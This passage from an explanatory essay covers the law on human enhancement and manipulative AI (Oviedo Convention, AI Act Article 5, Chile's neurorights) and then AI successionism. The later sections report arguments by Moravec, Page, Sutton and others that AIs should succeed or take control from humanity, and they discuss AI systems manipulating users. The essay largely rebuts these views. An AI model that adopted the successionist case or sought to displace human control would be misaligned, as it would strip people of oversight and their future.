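| Oviedo Convention | States that have ratified it, 31 by November 2025 | In force since December 1999 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Nobody; it guides governments, researchers and companies | In effect since 12 November 2025 |
| Chile's amendment | Public bodies and private parties in Chile | In force since October 2021 |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Those who supply or use AI systems in the EU | Original bans apply since February 2025 |

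The Oviedo Convention has large gaps in membership. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) shows that France, Spain and Switzerland have ratified it, while Italy, Poland and the Netherlands have only signed. Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States have done neither, though they have rules of their own.

### Force

The law is clearest about forced enhancement. Under Article 5 of the Oviedo Convention, doctors may intervene only after a person has given free and informed consent, which the person may withdraw at any time. Secretly adding a moral enhancement to the water supply, as Parker Crutchfield suggested, would plainly violate this principle. However, the article covers interventions "in the health field", so a company that sold enhancements outside medicine might argue that it did not apply. A state might also invoke Article 26, which allows states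 to restrict some of the convention's rights by law where necessary to protect public health, because Crutchfield described his proposal as a public health measure.

In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Czech Republic's system of compulsory childhood vaccination did not violate the European Convention on Human Rights. The authorities had fined a father and kept unvaccinated children out of nursery school, but had not vaccinated anyone by force. Vaccination protects other people as well as the recipient, so a state would find it much harder to justify similar penalties for refusing a drug that only made people more productive.

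Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention is stricter because consent cannot override it. It allows changes to a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and forbids any change that aims to alter the genomes of descendants. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) kept the wording, clarified that nobody may use edited embryos, eggs or sperm to have a child, and left the definition of disease to accepted medical standards. A competent adult could therefore receive a gene edit to prevent HIV infection but not one to improve a normal memory.

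Article 13 prevents an editing race within the states that follow it, as Sparrow might want, but also rules out changes an adult might choose for good reasons. Because it covers only modification of the genome, it does not stop parents from selecting an unedited embryo by its predicted IQ. It also does not cover drugs or implants unless they change the genome.

### Manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act addresses manipulation directly. It prohibits an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

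- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or in fact do so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They lead someone to make a decision she would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

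These rules would probably cover a chatbot that tricked a lonely man into giving away his savings, but they fit the slow shaping of preferences less well. The woman whose recommender gave her a taste for outrage may not have been deceived by any single video, and the harm might be too small or too hard to prove. She might also say that she was watching exactly what she wanted. The law protects her ability to decide, but it has no clear test for whether a system has changed the desires behind her decisions. According to the Act's preamble, a provider need not have intended to cause harm, which helps when a system learned manipulative methods by itself.

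Chile's amendment is broader. It requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires legislators to protect brain activity and the information it produces. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, later tested it in court. He had bought an Emotiv headset, which records electrical signals from the brain, and complained that the American company kept his data and would not let him export it without a paid licence.

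In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled in his favour. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine whether the device met Chilean rules. The judges did not accept that agreeing to the product's general terms counted as specific consent to the use of his data for research. The ruling shows that a court will enforce the amendment against a foreign company, but the device in this case only read brain activity and did not alter it. When the court ruled, a bill with more detailed rules had passed the Senate but was not yet law.

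UNESCO's recommendation is closer to enhancement, but Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* confirms that it is not legally binding. It advises against non-therapeutic use of neurotechnology on children and insists on explicit consent, according to ITEdgeNews' *Ethics of neurotechnology*. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that it also calls for closer oversight of products that may influence behaviour or create dependency. This wording describes the outrage recommender's effects better than the AI Act does, but a recommender that reaches the brain only through a screen is not normally neurotechnology.

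### Pressure

None of these rules deals with the pressure on Ana. The official explanatory report to the Oviedo Convention says consent is free when a patient gives it "in the absence of any pressure from anyone". If Ana's manager told her to take the drug or lose her job, a court could find that her consent was not free. If she takes it because Ben has, no particular person has pressured her, and her doctor can still explain every risk before she signs the form with a clear mind.

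Employment rules offer limited protection. UNESCO warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity, and the AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. In the United States, a 2008 law prohibits employers from using genetic information in hiring or promotion. A similar rule could forbid employers to ask about implants. But an employer who never asked could still promote whoever finished the most work, which might usually be the person with the implant.

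Governments have acted against an enhancement race in sport. More than 190 states have joined UNESCO's 2005 convention against doping, which commits them to support drug testing and restrict the supply of banned substances. Unlike the recommendation on neurotechnology, the convention is legally binding. Only one runner can win a gold medal however fast they all become, so its value is almost purely positional, and spectators lose little if everyone runs without drugs.

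A similar ban would do more harm elsewhere. If a drug helped researchers find a treatment for dementia sooner, patients would benefit even if no researcher gained an advantage over another. Limits on working hours would be a better remedy for the nurse, because they would remove the reason for taking the drug while leaving it available to people who wanted it for other purposes. International competition is harder to control with either bans or limits on hours, because a country that restricted enhancement might fear falling behind one that did not.

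### What people say they want

The most useful large survey comes from the Pew Research Center, which questioned 10,260 American adults in November 2021. Pew asked whether they would want a brain chip implant that let them process information far more quickly and accurately. About 20% said they definitely or probably would, and 78% said they would not. When asked about widespread use, 13% thought it would be a good idea for society, 56% thought it would be a bad one, and the rest were not sure.

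In the Pew survey, 60% of respondents thought most people would feel pressure to get a brain implant if the implants became widespread, and 59% said the implants would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. Pew also asked about gene editing to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease. While 48% would want this for their own baby and 49% would not, 73% thought most parents would feel pressure to use it if it became common.

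Pew conducted this survey in one country five years ago, before ChatGPT existed and before Neuralink had put an implant in a person, so opinions may have changed. Respondents were also judging a hypothetical device at a time when hardly anyone around them had one.

A survey that Michelle Meyer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023 suggests that people are more willing to use reproductive technology to give a child an advantage when they think most others already do. Meyer's team asked 6,823 Americans to imagine that they were already having IVF, and that a free and safe service could slightly raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college. When the service was embryo screening, 38% said they were more likely than not to use it, and when it was gene editing, 28% did. Respondents who were told that 90% of people in their position used the service were more willing to use it than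 those who were told that 10% did.

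## Replacing humans with machines instead of enhancing them

An enhancement race might change people against their wishes, but people would still exist afterwards. AI successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to succeed humanity, even if no humans remain. Critics often treat it as the natural end point of transhumanism, and some of its advocates do not clearly distinguish the two.

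### Three futures that people confuse

A woman alive today can imagine three worlds a century from now. In the first, her great-grandchildren have altered their genes and brains until they are posthuman. In the second, they are much like her and live alongside AI systems far more intelligent than they are. In the third, she has no living descendants, and machines run the city where she lived.

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes the many people in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves from successionists, who would accept separately built AIs that displace people "like an invasive species". Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist" because the present human species could disappear either way. People who want posthumans and ordinary humans to live side by side hold what Torres calls the coexistence view.

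This is a broad use of "extinction". Gene-edited great-grandchildren would still be human by ancestry, unlike a machine built from scratch, so their arrival would not make humans extinct.

In the second future, people could survive but lose control. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values as they think about morality, once developers have aligned and tested them. The paper doesn't argue for extinction, but giving up control could lead to it if the AIs' values shifted until they regarded humans as a poor use of resources.

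### From "Mind Children" to the "worthy successor"

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave successionism its best-known early statement in *Mind Children* (1988), where he predicted a "postbiological" world in which "artificial progeny" had usurped humanity. He drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first living things were clay crystals, which carbon-based organisms later displaced. Moravec expected machines to displace DNA similarly. People already pass on much of what they know through culture, and machines could eventually continue that culture without them.

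*In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 1987 text in which Moravec expected people to "take pride" when the machines that replaced them called themselves "our descendants". Moravec also imagined humans joining the machines. His book *Mind Children* describes a robot surgeon that transfers a patient's mind to a computer, layer by layer.

Comparing machines to descendants is less reassuring than it sounds, because children take their parents' place when the parents grow old and die, and nobody thinks the children may hasten those deaths.

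In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recounts an argument between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. When Musk worried about what would happen to humans, Page accused him of being "specieist", meaning that he treated some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon.

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that succession is inevitable. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

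1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton's conclusion covers "augmented humans" as well as AI, so it does not favour the third future over the first. The first step is also weaker than the others. Countries have limited some technologies without a world government, and nearly every clinic has so far followed the rules against editing embryos. The fourth step is doubtful among humans, since the cleverest people rarely rule, but it is more plausible when the gap in intelligence is like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

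Even a sound argument that succession is inevitable would not show that it is good. Sutton argues separately that it is. He ranks the arrival of designed minds with the formation of stars and the beginning of life, thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring, and warns against feeling entitled to the future because humans were here first. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Patel replied that kinship is not enough reason to hand over the future, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand it to them.

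Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, is more selective about which machines should take over. His episode *Richard Ngo* is part of a podcast about which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He calls such an intelligence a "worthy successor" and has said it would have to be conscious and keep creating new kinds of value. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in a San Francisco mansion.

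Nobody knows how many people agree with him. Torres calls the replacement of humans by separate AIs "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley, but relies mainly on anecdotes, such as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's report that he often meets AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out.

### Could machines matter without having a right to replace people?

The moral argument for succession has roughly this form:

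1. What matters morally is mind, or the value that minds create, and not species.
2. Machines could have minds.
3. They could have far more of what matters, because they could be more numerous, live longer and feel greater joy.
4. So a world of machines could be better than a world of humans.
5. So it would be good, or acceptable, for machines to take humanity's place.

The first step is reasonable, since a machine that could suffer and keep promises would deserve respect whatever it was made of. The second is unresolved. If it is true, the third follows fairly easily, because a computer can copy a program in seconds.

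The main difficulty is the last step. A family of six might get more out of a large house than the retired couple who own it, but that does not entitle the family to evict the couple and move in. Sutton's own language supports sharing over replacement. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he suggests it may be right to treat some AIs as citizens instead of tools, and thinks it would be unethical to keep powerful ones as slaves. Being citizens would not give AIs the right to take over a country and get rid of everyone else who lives there.

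A successionist could reply that machines might matter more than people, just as people are usually thought to matter more than frogs. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes this possibility seriously in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. If Allen Buchanan is right that moral status depends on a threshold, no machine could have higher moral status than humans. Even if he is wrong, higher standing might justify saving a machine before a person in an emergency, but that falls far short of justifying the removal of people who are obstructing no one.

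Replacing humans gains almost nothing over sharing with them, even for someone who gives no weight to rights and cares only about the total amount of value. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom compare giving digital minds all resources with giving them 99.99% and leaving humans 0.01%. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, the human share would still be 100 times the whole of today's economy. The Sun gives out nearly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, so there would be plenty to share.

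This shows that machines would not need to displace people, but a machine that cared nothing for humans might do so for even a tiny gain. Torres expects this, arguing that posthumans would have no reason to keep people who were useless to them and used up resources.

Uncertainty about whether the successors would be conscious is another reason to wait. If they felt nothing, the universe might lose everything that mattered. Bostrom argued in 2003 that for someone who counts all future lives, reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In his 2026 paper, he favours much shorter waits because he counts only people already alive. A successionist who cares about cosmic value should use the earlier calculation, and so should be willing to wait.

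### What Peter Thiel said

In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed the technology investor Peter Thiel. Douthat said that a number of people deeply involved in AI saw it as a way to create a successor species or merge mind and machine, and he asked whether Thiel dismissed this as fantasy. He also asked whether Thiel "would prefer the human race to endure".

*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reproduces the exchange between Douthat and Thiel. Thiel began with "Uh." When Douthat pointed out that he was hesitating, Thiel said he didn't know, started a sentence twice without finishing it, and then said, "There's so many questions implicit in this." Douthat then asked more simply whether the human race should survive, and Thiel answered, "Yes."

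Thiel then said he wanted technology to let people transform their hearts and minds as well as their "whole body". Later in the interview he rejected uploading as a substitute, saying, "I'd rather have my body."

Wright presents Thiel's hesitation as part of a long Silicon Valley tradition that expects machines to replace humanity. In Torres's narrower reading, Thiel seems to want a new, immortal species that keeps its biological bodies, and Torres finds no sign that he endorses replacement by separate AIs. Thiel may also have been unsure whether "the human race" would include the transformed people he hopes for. His later remarks fit this last reading best, although a pause is weak evidence for any of them. An account that mentions the hesitation should also mention that he answered "Yes".

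### What Elon Musk said

A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Musk first compared humanity to one as a warning. In an August 2014 post quoted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that it was increasingly probable that they were. In April 2025 he wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be a bootloader.

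On 5 October 2026 another user recalled that Musk had been "calling it SI [superintelligence] in 2014". Musk replied that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Musk's earlier posts leave little doubt that the bootloader is humanity, though this post, which Torres reproduces, does not mention humanity.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took Musk's statement to mean that he was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI thought Musk meant that people were building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) describes a milder shift, in which Musk recast his old warning but continued to stress the risks of AI.

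The post describes what would count as success, but not what would happen to people. The bootloader comparison implies that humans would finish their main job, but not that they would die out, since a computer does not normally delete its bootloader. Musk said more in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October, which the Chinese site Huxiu translated as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). He doubted that humans could keep control of AIs vastly more intelligent than themselves, and expected such AIs to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He thought an AI with a deep curiosity about the universe would value human civilisation and want to preserve it.

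In the interview, Musk seems to expect humans to lose control but hope they will survive. But curiosity is poor protection, since a curious zoologist may need only a few hundred chimpanzees and may keep them in cages. Musk has also moved towards Page's view, which he once resisted, since he now describes as a success an outcome he used to hope would not happen.

### Torres on eugenics

Torres argues that transhumanism and successionism both have roots in eugenics. Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted certain groups within humanity to dominate the others, while transhumanists, in Torres's account, want a new species to dominate everyone. Torres uses the term "digital eugenics" for the plan to abandon biology, whether by uploading people or by building separate AIs to take over.

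Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics. Julian Huxley published his essay on transhumanism before serving as president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But an idea's origin does not determine whether it is wrong. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and nobody rejects correlation for that reason.

Torres's charge is more serious if it is about what the ideas share now. Eugenicists ranked some lives above others and decided on other people's behalf that the lower-ranked should give way. Successionists who would accept human extinction do both. The Transhumanist Declaration does not decide for others, because it gives the right to enhance only to people who want it. Embryo selection is a harder case because parents rank possible children, but choosing an embryo takes nothing from anyone already born.

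Torres could accept this distinction and still expect voluntary enhancement to end in replacement, because ordinary people would become useless to the enhanced. But societies already support many people who do no paid work, such as the very old, partly because those people have rights and families. Enhanced people, unlike machines, would have unenhanced parents, cousins and friends.

### Hughes's reply

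In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, James Hughes (2026) argues that Nicholas Agar's case against radical enhancement applies to superintelligence instead. Hughes defends transhumanism on the grounds that enhanced people keep their ties to family and society. A woman who receives a brain implant for dementia and then a gene therapy that slows her ageing is "still someone's daughter", he writes, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. He argues that enhanced humans arrive "one at a time", through medical systems that democracies can regulate and fund, whereas superintelligent machines are arriving "all at once" and not even their creators understand them.

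Hughes does not believe in objective moral facts, so he does not think humans are objectively preferable to machines. He argues that people are still entitled to protect the only creators of value they know of. He wants to widen the moral circle, but only to beings prepared to live with humans in rough equality and under moral rules that both sides can understand. Widening it does not require letting newcomers "murder or subjugate" those already inside.

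He therefore proposes a cautious immigration policy for machine minds. The machines would start without legal personhood, and democratic states would grant them more rights as they earned trust. This is a good answer to the successionist argument because he accepts that machines could matter but denies that this would entitle them to take over.

Hughes's contrast between medicine and AI is weaker. Musk owns Neuralink, and Sam Altman has backed both an embryo-editing company and a brain-interface company, so some of the "oligarchs" Hughes fears in AI are also selling enhancement. Like medical enhancements, AI systems are released one after another, and governments can regulate them. The contrast is strongest on speed, because surgeons fit brain implants one patient at a time, while a company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of users in a day.

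The argument is weaker for radical cognitive enhancement. Suppose a treatment made a thousand people as far beyond Einstein in intelligence as he was beyond a small child. They would still have human parents and the right to vote, but nobody else could follow their plans or check their reasons, and they would no longer be roughly equal to other people. Enhancing people in many small steps would not prevent this, because each group might understand the next while those who had stopped at the beginning understood none of the later ones. A state could slow the process by licensing each stage, but it could hardly apply an immigration test to its own citizens once the treatment had worked.

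Brain emulations pose an even harder problem for Hughes. An emulated engineer would begin with human memories and a human family, so she would be much less alien than a machine built from scratch. Hughes mentions uploading as one of many arbitrary places to draw the line between human and posthuman. But a company could create 1,000 copies of her all at once, run them at 100 times human speed, and get 100,000 years of engineering work every year. If each copy could vote, whoever owned enough computers could win an election.

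Hughes could answer with limits on copying and speed, such as one vote for each person scanned. Those limits would be sensible, but they would mean judging new minds by how fast they arrive, how many arrive, and whether others can check what they do. By those criteria, a slow and understandable AI might be less dangerous than a million copies of a human.

### Who could agree on humanity's behalf?

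Near the end of his conversation with Patel, Sutton says that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people would have no way to refuse it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 100,000 people later signed. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in". In the institute's poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it, while 5% favoured fast development with little regulation.

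The second condition gives the public a veto that the AI companies have not offered. But the statement is only a few lines long and does not specify which public would have to agree, how large a majority would be needed, or whether people could later change their minds. Americans make up about 4% of humanity, so an American majority could not consent on behalf of Nigerians or Indonesians. Even if people agreed to build a controllable superintelligence, they would not have agreed to let it replace them.

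The British government has proposed a stricter principle, that humans must always keep control of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree to it on 30 November 2026, in a speech published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

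Taken literally, the "always" in Burnham's principle rules out succession however many people want it, whereas the Statement's ban could end with public agreement. Burnham's principle also rules out the transfer of final authority in *AI 2040*. It would prevent one generation from giving away the control that later ones would need to reverse its mistakes. It does not determine which humans should be in control, so a dictator who used an obedient AI to alter his subjects' desires would satisfy it.

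Individuals can agree to some of what successionists want. A woman may upload her mind if she understands the danger, and a couple may decide to have no children. If enough couples decided this, humanity could dwindle without coercion. At one child per woman, each generation is about half the size of the last, so 8.3 billion people would fall to about 8 million in ten generations, about 280 years. South Korea's birth rate is already below that level. Such a decline would be voluntary only if it did not result from companies training AI companions to be preferred, and if later generations could still decide to have more children.

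A vote to hand the world to machines would bind those who voted against it, and they could never reverse it. A majority has no more right to agree to a minority's extinction than to sell that minority into slavery. Governments could not agree on their citizens' behalf either, because they hold power in trust for those citizens and may not give away their world to machines they consider worthier.
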